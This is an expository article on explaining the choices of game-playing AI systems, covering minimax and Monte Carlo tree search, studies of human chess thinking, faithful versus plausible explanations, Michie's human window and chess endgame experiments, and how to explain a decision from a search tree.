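# Explaining an AI's answer when its search does not resemble human reasoning

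## Search, heuristics and what people expect of an explanation

Explaining an AI system's answer means telling a person why the system produced it. This is fairly easy when the system follows steps that a person might have taken, such as applying a dozen written rules for approving a loan. Many systems work differently. A chess program compares millions of positions before it moves. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training, may combine rules of thumb that nobody has put into words. Yet people who ask why a system gave an answer usually expect to hear about goals and reasons. Board games show this mismatch most clearly, because the rules are fixed and psychologists have recorded what human players think about when they choose a move.

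### How a search program chooses

Search means finding an answer by generating possibilities and comparing their consequences. A chess program generates the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, then the answers to those replies. The search tree is the branching record of these moves, with the value the program gave to each position. A typical chess position has around 30 legal moves, so two moves by each side lead to about 810,000 positions. No program can follow an ordinary game to its end this way, so it has to stop at some point and estimate which side is better off.

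That estimate is the evaluation. It is a heuristic: a rule of thumb that rates an option without working out its consequences in full. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading chess program, computed it. Its developers had picked out features of a position, among them material, mobility, pawn structure and the safety of the king. Each feature had a weight, and the evaluation was the weighted sum v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where φ is the amount of a feature and w its weight. (Later versions use a small neural network instead.)

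Minimax is the rule that turns such estimates into a choice. It assumes that the opponent will always find the reply that is worst for the program. Take a position with three possible moves and two possible replies to each. The program evaluates the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers in its own favour:

| Move | Value after first reply | Value after second reply | Value minimax keeps |
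|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | +9 | −5 | −5 |

The program plays move B because B at worst leaves the game level. Move C would win the equivalent of a queen against a careless opponent but lose a rook against a careful one. In a deeper tree, the program applies the same rule level by level from the bottom, keeping the lowest value where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is to move.

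A process account states the computation that produced a choice. Here, the complete account is that the program valued six positions, kept the value of the worse reply to each move, and chose the move with the highest of those three values. A chess player who asked about the move would expect something more like "B keeps the king safe".

When a chess program prefers move B to move A, the explanation "B keeps the king safe" is accurate only if king safety decided the choice. Suppose B scores two pawns higher than A. If the king-safety term favors B by 2.5 pawns and everything else combined favors A by half a pawn, then king safety was decisive. If the two pawns are all material, king safety made no difference, even though the king may be safe after B and a coach might recommend the move for that reason. Anyone with access to the program can check by setting the weight on king safety to zero,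 running the search again and seeing whether B still scores higher.

Even in a program this simple, different searches can produce the same answer. Classical chess programs add alpha-beta pruning, which skips branches that cannot change the result. If the program had examined B first, and then the −2 reply to A and the −5 reply to C before the alternatives, it could have stopped after four positions. A reply worth −2 is enough to show that A cannot beat B's 0, whatever the other reply is worth. The program would still have chosen B, but an accurate explanation of how it did so would be different.

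AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues introduced at the AI company DeepMind, searches differently. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree through repeated trials and spends more of them on the moves that look better. A neural network guides the trials with two outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability, and the value output estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Each trial follows a path down the tree from the current position, favouring moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the path, and the program includes that value in the average for every move along the path. Finally, the program chooses a move based on how many trials each one received.

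As trials accumulate in the example above, they concentrate on the reply to C that is better for the opponent, so C's average falls towards −5. If the trials stayed evenly spread between the two replies, C would average +2, the highest of the three, and averaging would give the wrong answer.

The network's numbers come from self-play. Training moved the value output closer to the results of games and the policy output closer to the search's final move preferences. The network has no hand-entered weight for king safety that someone could set to zero. A network may even carry out learned look-ahead, considering future moves internally although no one programmed a search into it.

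### How much people and machines search

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, compared de Groot's records with a repetition of the experiment, in which 48 Swiss players considered the same position. De Groot's five grandmasters mentioned an average of 35 positions in 9.6 minutes, and the twelve Swiss masters averaged 58 in 11.3 minutes. Weaker players did not examine significantly fewer positions, but the masters found much better moves and considered fewer first moves (3.2 on average, against 6.5 for players two classes below). Much of the masters' advantage seems to come from which moves they choose to examine.

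Chess programs examine far more positions than de Groot's grandmasters mentioned. IBM said that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine up to 200 million positions a second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that Stockfish examined roughly 60 million a second and AlphaZero 60 thousand. At those speeds, in the 9.6 minutes that the grandmasters took, Stockfish would examine about 35 billion positions and AlphaZero about 35 million, or a million for each one that a grandmaster mentioned.

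Estimates of how much human players search are uncertain. A think-aloud record contains only what the player mentions, and Gobet suspected that the test position was too easy for masters. Using harder positions, Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, found that strong masters searched far more, sometimes ten times as much as in earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli (2011), in *Expertise in complex decision making*, found that players now search substantially faster than de Groot's did, though their results supported his overall conclusions. Even if humans search ten times as much as earlier studies found, AlphaZero searches a hundred thousand times as much as they do.

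People and programs both search, but on different scales. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) captures people's choices in a board game with a heuristic search model. The AlphaZero researchers called their program's selective search "arguably" more human-like than Stockfish's. With a thousandth of Stockfish's search, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against it and lost six. Good heuristics can replace a great deal of searching, in a person or a program. This makes a move easier to explain in one way, because the tree is smaller, but harder in another, because more of the choice depends on a network's numbers, where there is no list of named features to read.

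Gobet also prints one player's record in full, and it is very different from a search tree. The player, a strong amateur, spends 13 minutes on 52 positions. He notes that his isolated pawn is weak but dynamic, thinks he should keep pieces on the board and attack the king, worries that one capture is dangerous, and then pushes a pawn on the other side of the board. He gives a reason for almost every step. The move he chose scores 1 on Gobet's scale, where 5 is a winning move and 0 a losing one.

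### What people want to be told

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology to find out how people explain things to each other. His first conclusion is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they often leave the alternative, which Miller calls the foil, unspoken. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either choice. The same applies to the example with three moves. The answer to "Why B rather than C?" is that C loses a rook to the best reply, but "Why B rather than A?" needs a different answer.

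People also explain an event by selecting a few of its causes. Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident, only a few paragraphs long, whose causal chain contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. When asked how the accident might have been avoided, readers pointed to unusual events, such as the victim's decision to take a different route home. People find bare statistics less satisfying than causes, which is a problem for a value output such as "+0.4" because it gives no cause.

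People explain deliberate actions mostly by citing the actor's beliefs and desires, and they readily extend this habit to things that aren't human. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. Miller draws on such work to argue that people will expect the same kind of explanation from machines. That seems likely, although most of the studies he reviews are about how people explain human actions, often in short invented stories.

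Not everyone accepts that every explanation has a foil. Miller reports a dissenting view that people sometimes ask a question out of curiosity and just want the whole causal story. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) mention the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's doubts, but still recommend contrastive explanations because they are simpler to produce than a complete account of a system. That practical reason is enough here, and people who name a foil also show which part of the decision puzzles them.

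The expectation of reasons is harder to meet. Minimax chooses every move with the same aim, the highest worst-case value. The computation need not include any intermediate purpose, such as protecting the king. Miller borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?", a request for a process, and "what for?", a request for a purpose. Planets are round because of physical processes, whereas people make ball bearings round so that they roll. A listener who asks "what for?" about move B is asking for a purpose that the program may not contain.

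People may not meet this standard themselves. Miller remarks that everyday talk of beliefs and desires "describes how we think we think". *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* (Chassy and Gobet, 2011) treats the stored patterns that direct a chess master's attention as unavailable to conscious inspection. A master can report which moves they considered, but probably not why those moves came to mind.

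### Three questions in one "why"

Someone who asks "Why did it do that?" may be asking for any of three things, and a good answer to one may be useless for the others.

Someone who wants to know why the answer is good needs a justification, which can be sound whatever computation produced the answer. For example, a chess player can check the justification "B keeps the king safe" on the board without knowing anything about the program.

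People may instead want to know how the system reached the answer, as a programmer does when looking for a fault. Only an account of the process explains that. If the program had chosen B because a bug gave every reply to B the value zero, the justification for B would still hold, so it would not reveal the bug.

People may also want to know what the system will do in other cases. Miller cites Heider's view that people look for explanations largely to predict and control. In the small example, the process account serves this purpose very well, because a reader can tell from it that the program would switch to A if the second reply to A were worth +2 instead of −2. Someone who believed that the program cares about its king would not expect this switch.

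With larger systems, being able to predict behaviour is different from understanding the process that produces it. A correct description of MCTS does not allow anyone to predict AlphaZero's next move. However, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who studied thousands of its games, could describe its style, including a notable tendency to give up material early for gains that come much later. Knowing this tendency helps an opponent know what to expect, but it does not explain the computation behind it.

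### Faithful and intelligible

A process account is faithful if it matches what the system computed. An explanation is intelligible if the people who receive it can follow and use it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make a closely related distinction for language-processing systems between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They point out that an explanation can have either property without the other. This is the central difficulty in explaining a system that does not reason as people do, because an accurate account of it may be useless to them and a clear one may be false.

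A printout of all 35 billion evaluations behind a Stockfish move would be perfectly faithful, but it would lie far outside what Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, called the human window, the range of programs whose working a person can both understand and carry out. Miller points out more generally that showing someone a chain of causes is not enough to explain anything. Shortening the printout doesn't necessarily help. "It compared billions of positions and this move had the best worst case" is brief, easy to follow and true, but it applies to every move the program makes, so it cannot explain why the program chose this move over another.

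A clear but false account is more dangerous. A rationalisation justifies a decision but is presented as an account of how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an easy way to produce rationalisations, which is to train a second program on explanations written by people and have it write one for each of the first program's decisions. These explanations will sound right, but nothing guarantees that they match how the first program decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning, which they think may be the worst case of all.

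Miller is more permissive. He suggests that when an explanation is meant to win trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. This might be defensible when the answer is known to be good and the listener only has to act on it. But the judge has to decide how far to rely on the program, and a persuasive story unconnected to the computation makes that decision worse.

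An explanation needs a test that it could fail, such as setting the king-safety weight to zero. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also sets this condition. Careful reading will not expose a rationalisation because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. Showing that users do better with explanations than without is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that highlights random meaningful words when the program is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust, even though every highlight would misrepresent what influenced the program.

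Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any account shorter than the computation leaves something out, and Jacovi and Goldberg write that a strictly faithful one "will likely never be found". They ask instead for accounts that are faithful enough for a given use. The explanation "B rather than C, because C loses a rook to the best reply" omits nearly everything the program did, but it still correctly states why the program chose B over C.

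A justification is acceptable if it is labelled as one. A grandmaster who comments on AlphaZero's games can write that a move is strong because it shuts the enemy bishop out of play, and readers can check the claim on the board. The comment becomes a rationalisation only when someone presents it as the program's reason. For the small example, an honest explanation might be: "B is a good move because it keeps the king safe. The program chose it by comparing worst cases, and king safety may have played no part."

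## Judging whether an understandable account can exist

Looking for an accurate, intelligible explanation makes sense only if one can exist. For some problems, every correct method may be too long for a person to grasp or too laborious to apply. Donald Michie studied this question using chess endgames, in which only a few pieces remain. Endgames suit the question because a computer can work out the right result for every position, so anyone can check a proposed explanation against all the correct results, which is possible in few other subjects.

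### Four programs for one ending

One of Michie's examples was king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from almost every position. The computer scientists van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, describe four kinds of program that could play it:

- A table lists every position with its best move. There are about 4 million positions, not counting mirror images. The program looks up the current one and plays the move beside it.
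- A full search stores only the rules of chess and applies minimax, following the possible continuations to the end of the game.
- Move rules sort positions into classes by their features and give each class a move. A learning program can derive such rules from the table by looking for features that positions with the same best move have in common.
- Subgoal rules also sort positions into classes, but give each class an intermediate goal, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. The program then searches only far enough to reach that goal.

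Subgoals save a great deal of work because a search tree grows exponentially with depth. With ten options at every turn, looking ten turns ahead means following 10 billion sequences, but a subgoal at the fifth turn splits this into two searches of five turns each, which together follow only 200,000.

Michie wanted to know whether a person could understand why a program's method works, and whether a person could carry the method out. The answers differ:

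| Program | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Table | No | Yes, by looking up each position |
| Full search | Yes | No |
| Move rules | If the features mean something to a player | If there are few enough rules |
| Subgoal rules | Yes | If there are few subgoals and the searches are short |

A beginner could play the ending perfectly by looking up moves in a printed copy of the table. But they couldn't tell from an entry why its move helps, and some moves may look wrong even to a master. By contrast, a reader can check the full search's few principles in minutes but could never follow the continuations in their head. Subgoal rules with few subgoals fall inside the human window, where a person can both understand the method and carry it out mentally. A reader could still understand a program with hundreds of subgoals, but nobody could keep track of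 them during a game.

Van Emden and Vellino point out that the middle of the range also suits computers. The table needs the most memory and the full search needs the most processing, so the cheapest machine able to play the ending would run something in between. They infer that programming with concepts saves money. This does not show that a person could use such a program, since the best compromise for a computer might contain thousands of rules. The saving has also disappeared for small endings, because even the cheapest computer can now hold the whole table.

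### Toronto and the steel mill

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had a program use a table of moves to defend the rook's side in the chess ending of queen against rook. The former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day played the queen's side, which masters can ordinarily win against any human opponent. They tried many times and failed, and then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not tell them, and the program could not supply the ideas because its table contained only moves. Michie called the missing part a conceptual interface, meaning a description of the program's working in terms of the goals and themes that people use.

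The episode showed that this program contained no ideas that could be given as an explanation. A person might still find ideas that would explain the defence, and Michie's later studies investigated whether this was possible.

Michie believed that programs without a conceptual interface could be dangerous outside games. His example was a Dutch steel mill where, in the 1970s, the Hoogovens company put a computer in charge of the rollers that flatten hot slabs of steel into sheet. Each roller has to run faster than the one before, and an error can bring the whole line to a very expensive stop. Human operators stayed on to supervise the computer and could override it. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not understand how the line behaved under computer control, and were tempted to intervene when it was working better than they could have run it themselves. Once they had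 learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have.

Shapiro (1983) adds in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that the mill became less productive than plants with traditional controls. An 18-month study recommended displays that would help operators predict the system's performance and understand its decisions, instead of only showing the state of the process.

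The control program used accurate mathematical models, so its designers presumably understood it, but the operators did not. The human window therefore depends on who has to understand the system, and a designer's belief that it is intelligible is little evidence that the people who will supervise it can understand it.

### How much experts can learn from a table

Michie's group at the Turing Institute in Glasgow tested whether a specialist could turn a table into usable ideas. The specialist was John Roycroft, a leading endgame scholar who had played rook against knight without a mistake in an earlier test. This time the ending was king and two bishops against king and knight. Chess books had treated one defensive formation as a safe draw for the knight since 1851. Thompson's table showed that the bishops can win from nearly every position, in up to 66 moves.

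*Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) includes Roycroft's own account. He first studied for about three months from existing books and about fifteen complete winning lines, without access to the table. He then played ten winning positions against the table, winning eight and giving up on two after about 70 moves each. The shortest possible wins added up to 38% of the moves he played.

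Roycroft then consulted the table as much as he liked and played ten new positions. He won seven and gave up on two. The remaining game ended after 105 moves, when someone entered a move wrongly with only nine still needed. His efficiency rose from 38% to 51%, but he won no more often. Ten games are too few to measure a small change, but they are enough to support Michie and Hayes-Michie's conclusion that he had partly mastered the ending.

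He developed ideas that were new to chess. One was the "box", a block of four squares that the bishops jointly control and can use to push the enemy king back. Another was a count of how many moves the king and knight need to reach their old refuge. He also divided the longest wins into five phases. The fourth lasts more than 20 moves, and he described it as "characterised at times by excruciating slowness and mystery".

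During that phase of a 1978 tournament game, the grandmaster David Bronstein, who had the bishops, moved his king to one square when the adjacent square was correct. The table shows that this lengthened the shortest win from 35 moves to 45. Roycroft remarked on how hard it is to give good reasons why such moves are inferior.

Michie and Hayes-Michie then chose an ending that they expected to be even less accessible, king and queen against king and two bishops. They sent thirteen chess masters a 71-move win with best play by both sides, the longest that the ending allows. (Their report calls all thirteen grandmasters, but lists only four with that title.) They asked the masters to describe the main features of the play, and included Roycroft's five phases of the other ending as a model. Three replied, all on condition of anonymity.

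One master saw no special phases in the win. Another divided it at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third at moves 10 and 43. The third also compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen. They disagreed about White's king too, which the first called "not very active" and the second put at the centre of the explanation. The second, who wrote by far the longest reply, doubted the exercise: "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" This master suspected that no organised pattern determined the order of the manoeuvres, and expected teachers to devise patterns anyway, "real or imaginary".

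The report suggests that the other ten were awed by the complexity of the problem, but they may have been busy. The disagreements among the three replies are better evidence, since experts who had found real phases should have put the boundaries in similar places. Still, each of the three had only one winning line to work from, and the master who wrote the longest reply asked for more lines.

### Rules that people can read

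Learning programs could already derive correct rules for small chess endings from examples, but the rules were so complicated that chess experts could not follow them. Shapiro's thesis describes a method, structured induction, that clearly overcame this problem. An expert first divides the question into smaller questions, and divides those again until each needs only a few tests. The expert then supplies examples for each small question, and a learning program turns them into a short rule.

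Shapiro's harder test was an ending in which White has a king and a pawn at the edge of the board, one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. With White to move, there are 209,718 legal positions. The task was to decide whether White can win. Chess masters Shapiro consulted thought nobody could ever write a complete and usable set of rules for this. Structured induction produced one, with nine linked rules on four levels, and it classified every position correctly. Human experts supplied the examples, and the result was later checked against a complete table.

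The finished rules can also generate explanations. In a sample answer Shapiro proposed, White is not winning because the position of Black's king makes a double attack possible, which delays the pawn's promotion. This is a process account because the program reaches its verdict by applying those same rules.

Most of this success came from how the expert divided the problem. The structured rules needed only 61 examples, while a single undivided rule needed 175. When Shapiro kept the 61 examples but removed the structure, the resulting rules lost about 84% of their power to classify positions. This dependence on the expert is also a limitation, because structured induction needs someone who already understands the subject well enough to divide it.

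Michie's group tried to automate the division too. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL proposes new concepts and prompts a person to name them. In one session, a user entered two illegal positions with the kings on neighbouring squares. The program first proposed an overly general rule, which the user rejected. It then grouped rank 4 with rank 5, and rank 5 with rank 6, under a new relation, and the user named this "adjacent". Users can reject any concept that makes no sense to them, which helps keep the rules readable. When the researchers had the program accept every proposal automatically, it usually adopted false rules as well.

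The grandmaster John Nunn, one of the thirteen masters who received the 71-move win, took a more traditional approach. *Chess endgame news* (Haworth, 2019) describes the three books in which Nunn used Thompson's tables to analyse more than twenty endings, and reports that he was confident people would continue to explain endings "in more human friendly terms". The books show that an expert can draw much readable advice from tables, but not how well a reader could play any of the endings afterwards, the question Roycroft's two tests addressed.

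### What a shorter account loses

The rules of chess and minimax are enough to write a short, correct program for any chess ending. Van Emden and Vellino estimate that such a program for the whole game would need only about 10,000 bytes of code, although it could never finish running. A short account therefore isn't necessarily one a person can use. Someone looking at one queen-against-rook position every second, nonstop, would need 46 days to see them all.

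An author usually has to leave something out to make a method usable. For example, in king and pawn against king, one of the simplest chess endings, White wins if the pawn can outrun the black king. According to Haworth, this rule covers 75.7% of White's wins when Black is to move. A player who knew only this rule, and assumed that White could not win otherwise, would misjudge about 12,000 of the 84,000 positions, or 14%.

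The remaining wins take much more effort to describe. Shapiro's complete solution has four more parts, including one for pawns at the edge of the board and another for pawns about to promote. Earlier programmers struggled with this ending because their growing sets of rules still failed to cover some positions. In the ending with the rook, Shapiro's team reached 99% accuracy before consulting any specialist, but that still left about 2,000 positions wrong. Correcting them took several more rounds of work with a chess master.

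An account can also omit detail without being wrong. Shapiro's rules determine whether White can win, but not which move wins or how many moves the win takes. Roycroft's ideas helped him choose moves, but he needed two to three times as many moves as the table.

The purpose of an account determines whether such losses matter. A tournament player is happy to win slowly, as someone noted in the longest reply to the 71-move problem. A steel mill supervisor may care most about the rare cases that a short account omits. Authors who know how often their account fails should tell the people who will rely on it. They can count the failures exactly for an endgame.

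### When learned rules help people and when they harm them

An expert may find a rule readable that other people cannot use. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises a stricter standard that Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learning program improves its predictions. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one communicates what it has learned in a way that people can use, and the only way to check this is to test those people.

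Muggleton and colleagues carried out the first such demonstration in 2018. A program learned a logical rule from a set of examples, and people who received the rule classified new cases better. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then asked whether a learned rule could also do harm. They defined the effect of an explanation as

E = C_ex − C,

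where C is people's average accuracy on new cases after studying examples alone, and C_ex is their accuracy after also studying an explanation based on the learned rule. The explanation helps if E is positive and harms if it is negative.

The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses because most adults play the ordinary game well. In the Island Game, players take turns occupying nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in another 15. Everyone saw the correct answers during training. Half also received explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had adapted from rules a program had learned.

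The rule for winning in two moves is short. A "pair" is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty. The player should make a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can then block only one. To win in three moves, the player should create a single pair that, once the opponent blocks it, leaves the player able to win in two. Written out in full, this second rule has seven clauses.

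Ai and colleagues analysed 58 online participants whose initial scores were close to average, 29 in each group. The explanations improved performance on wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and made no significant difference on wins in one. For wins in three, people who received explanations did worse afterwards (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

To account for this pattern, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. One concerns how hard a rule is to learn. They treat a learner as someone who searches among all the rules that could be built from a few templates and basic concepts. If there are m templates, p concepts and at most j conditions in a clause, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

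m^n · p^((1+j)n).

In the Island Game m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so there are 32^n possibilities for n clauses, or about a thousand for two clauses, a million for four and 34 billion for seven. When participants described their strategies in writing, the online group rarely covered more than two clauses, a group of students rarely covered more than four, and nobody described the seven-clause rule well.

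The other limit is how hard a rule is to apply. An explanation should help only if using it takes less mental work than solving the problem from the game's rules alone. Counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply, so the rule for winning in two moves saves work. The rule for winning in one move amounts to "make a move that wins", which saves none. This limit also explains why minimax, though short, is a poor lesson for a human player.

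The evidence for the exact limits is weak. The researchers estimated how many clauses people can manage from the same experiment they used to test the theory. They also counted the lack of a significant effect for wins in one move as confirmation, though a small experiment can easily miss an effect. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent benefit or harm, and neither did the small student group. The most important result for anyone writing explanations is that a correct, readable rule can leave people worse off than practice alone.

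Ai and colleagues suggested teaching complex rules in small steps, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) took up teaching in sequence. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), language models turned learned logic programs into explanations of a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about. The study compared people who learned from these explanations with people who learned alone and people who read short expert explanations. The machine-written explanations did "not yet suffice" to teach the strategy. Neither study repeats the Island Game comparison, so the evidence of harm still comes mainly from one modest experiment.

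### Signs that a problem lies outside the window

No known test can establish that a problem has no understandable solution. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that even how to investigate this is an open question. The endgame studies do suggest what to look for.

An understandable account is less likely to exist if the set of rules needed keeps growing, especially if each new rule covers fewer cases than the last. It is also less likely if experts who have all seen a solution disagree about its main stages, or if nobody can say why two nearly identical options have very different values, as with Bronstein's king move. The most direct test is to ask people to use a proposed account on new cases and compare them with people who never received it. If the account does not help, it may be beyond what they can understand, even if they say they understand it.

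Any of these signs may disappear when someone finds a better concept. The masters Shapiro consulted were wrong about the pawn ending. Roycroft could not have described the box before he studied the bishops. Grandmasters have since learned new ideas from AlphaZero's play.

Michie thought that people would be unable to understand many important problems. Michie and Hayes-Michie expected to find such problems in planning routes, interpreting signals and controlling industrial processes. In a conference address, Michie (1989) discussed limits to the theories that people can construct, and gave protein prediction as a scientific counterpart to the chess endings. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the structures of most proteins accurately, but it has not given chemists a short theory that they could apply by hand. The sizes of the problems also support Michie's view. Experts failed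 to describe the ending of queen against two bishops, which has about a hundred million positions, and the whole game of chess has perhaps 10^50.

However, the endgame studies set an unusually high standard. Michie's group chose endings for their difficulty, and the 71-move win was chosen as the longest in its ending. An account of perfect play also has to cover cases most people will never meet. The simplest rule for king and pawn against king covers three-quarters of the wins in the positions where it applies, and Roycroft won most of his games with ideas he could put into words. Partial accounts that people can use seem to be common, even for hard problems where a complete account is probably rare.

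People may also need much less than an account of the whole problem. Someone who only has to rely on an answer may be able to check it without following how the computer found it, as mathematicians do with some very long computer proofs. Someone who asks why a program preferred one move to another is asking about one decision, which may depend on only a few branches of its search tree.

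## Explaining a decision from its search tree

A program that uses Monte Carlo tree search can save its whole tree, which provides a full record of how it reached a decision. The record is usually far too big to read. *Explainable Search* (Baier and Kaisers, 2020), which proposed this kind of explanation as a research field, notes that trees with thousands of entries are hard to debug even for the algorithm's designer. Anyone explaining a decision therefore has to shorten the record while keeping whatever determined the choice.

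### How the tree grows

MCTS repeats four steps, and one pass through them is a trial:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program moves down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score on a formula, until it reaches a move it has not yet tried.
2. Expansion: it adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation: it estimates the value of the new position. Many programs do this by playing random moves to the end of the game, while AlphaZero uses its neural network.
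4. Backup: it includes that value in the average for every move along the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

The best-known selection formula comes from the computer scientists Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who published it in 2006:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · √(ln N / n(a)).

Q(a) is the mean value of the trials that went through move a, and n(a) is the number of those trials, also called visits. N is the total number of visits to the position where the program is choosing a move, ln is the natural logarithm, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is larger for moves that have done well so far. The second is larger for moves with few visits, and it grows slowly while a move goes unvisited, so the program eventually returns to every move. On the opponent's turn, the program measures Q from the opponent's side.

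Here is an invented example after 1,000 trials, with values from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

| Move | Visits | Mean value | Score if c = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 0.56 | 0.630 |
| B | 250 | 0.52 | 0.636 |
| C | 50 | 0.35 | 0.610 |

The program would try B next, although A has the better mean. If that trial ended in a position worth 0.20, B's mean would fall only to 0.519. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, which is A. This is safer than choosing by the mean, because one lucky trial can give a move a high mean, but a move gets hundreds of visits only if its results stay good.

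Visit counts are harder to interpret in AlphaZero, which replaces the second term with c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)), where P(a) is the probability that the network's policy output gives the move before any search. A move may get few visits because its P(a) is low, and in that case it would be misleading to say "the program studied C and rejected it".

### What 1,000 trials can support

The search tree provides a short answer to "Why A?", which is that A received 700 of the 1,000 trials and had the best average result. This accurately describes the process that led to A, but it doesn't justify the move with a reason that a chess player would recognise, such as "because it controls the centre".

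The answer to "Why not B?" is weaker than most listeners would expect, because A's mean is only 0.04 higher. If each trial were an independent game ending in a win or a loss, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.037, so chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. An accurate answer is that the program rated A slightly higher and that B may be just as good. Listing B's faults would exaggerate what the search found.

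In answer to "Why not C?", the tree shows only that C looked bad in the 50 trials it received. The question looks easier because the gap of 0.21 is three times its standard error, but that calculation treats the trials as repeated draws from a fixed set of outcomes, and a search keeps changing where its trials go. Suppose C is a sacrifice. The opponent has five replies, and the program has ten possible follow-ups to each, so 50 trials cover each combination about once. If one in ten follow-ups is worth 0.90 and the others about 0.29, the mean is 0.35. With more trials, the search would concentrate on the good follow-up, C's mean would climb towards 0.90, and the program would play C.

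An average can also make a bad move look good. Suppose one reply to A leaves the program at 0.10, but the search found it late and only 14 of A's 700 trials followed it. If the other 686 trials averaged 0.57, A's average would still be 0.56. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case from Connect Four. After five trials, one move had an average of +0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1, although the search had already proved that it lost. Before defending a move by its average, an explainer should check for replies that are bad for the program and run more trials on any that look suspicious.

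### Choosing what to show

Which part of the tree to present depends on what the listener wants to know:

| Question | What to show | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| What does the program expect to happen? | The principal variation | Enough trials along the whole line |
| Why not my move? | The best line beside the foil's line | Enough trials on the foil |
| What does this move tend to lead to? | A summary of the branches below it | A list of outcomes that matter |
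| Will this plan break a rule or miss a deadline? | A logical check of the tree | A formula for each rule |
| Is the result certain? | A proven win or loss | A search that reaches the end of the game |

In MCTS, the principal variation is the line that results from following the most visited move at every level. It is easy to extract and lets a listener picture the play the program predicts, but it is only a forecast. If each of the next five moves in the line has a 70% chance of being played, all five will be played about one time in six. The program also searches again at every turn and may replace the line it displayed a minute earlier. Later moves in the line also have less evidence behind them. If 40% of the visits continue to the main move at each level, A's 700 visits shrink to about seven by the fifth move after it.

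Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, built commands for explaining moves in Connect Four and in Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece across the board. One command shows the principal variation with the main alternatives at each step. Confidence intervals determine how it words each comparison, such as whether an alternative "could very well be equal" or is "definitely worse". This would suit move B in the example above.

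A second command, for the question "Why not this move?", shows the principal variation beside the search's predicted line after the foil. In the example, someone who asks about B would see A with its most likely continuation, then B with its own. This works well if one line soon reaches something the listener can recognise as bad, such as the loss of a rook.

But the foil may be nearly absent from the tree, because MCTS saves time by neglecting moves that look poor. Baier and Kaisers imagine a chess student who asks why the program suggests such a timid move when it could boldly capture the enemy queen. The capture leads to an obviously bad exchange, so a search guided by strong chess knowledge may never have examined it. Programs with alpha-beta pruning have a similar gap. They may drop a move after finding one strong reply to it, so the tree shows that the move is bad but not how bad.

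The remedy is to search again, which two of Baier and Kaisers's commands do. One gives extra trials to a neglected move, and the other repeats the search assuming the opponent will answer a given move in a particular way. The program then compares the new result with the old one, and sometimes the user's move turns out to be better.

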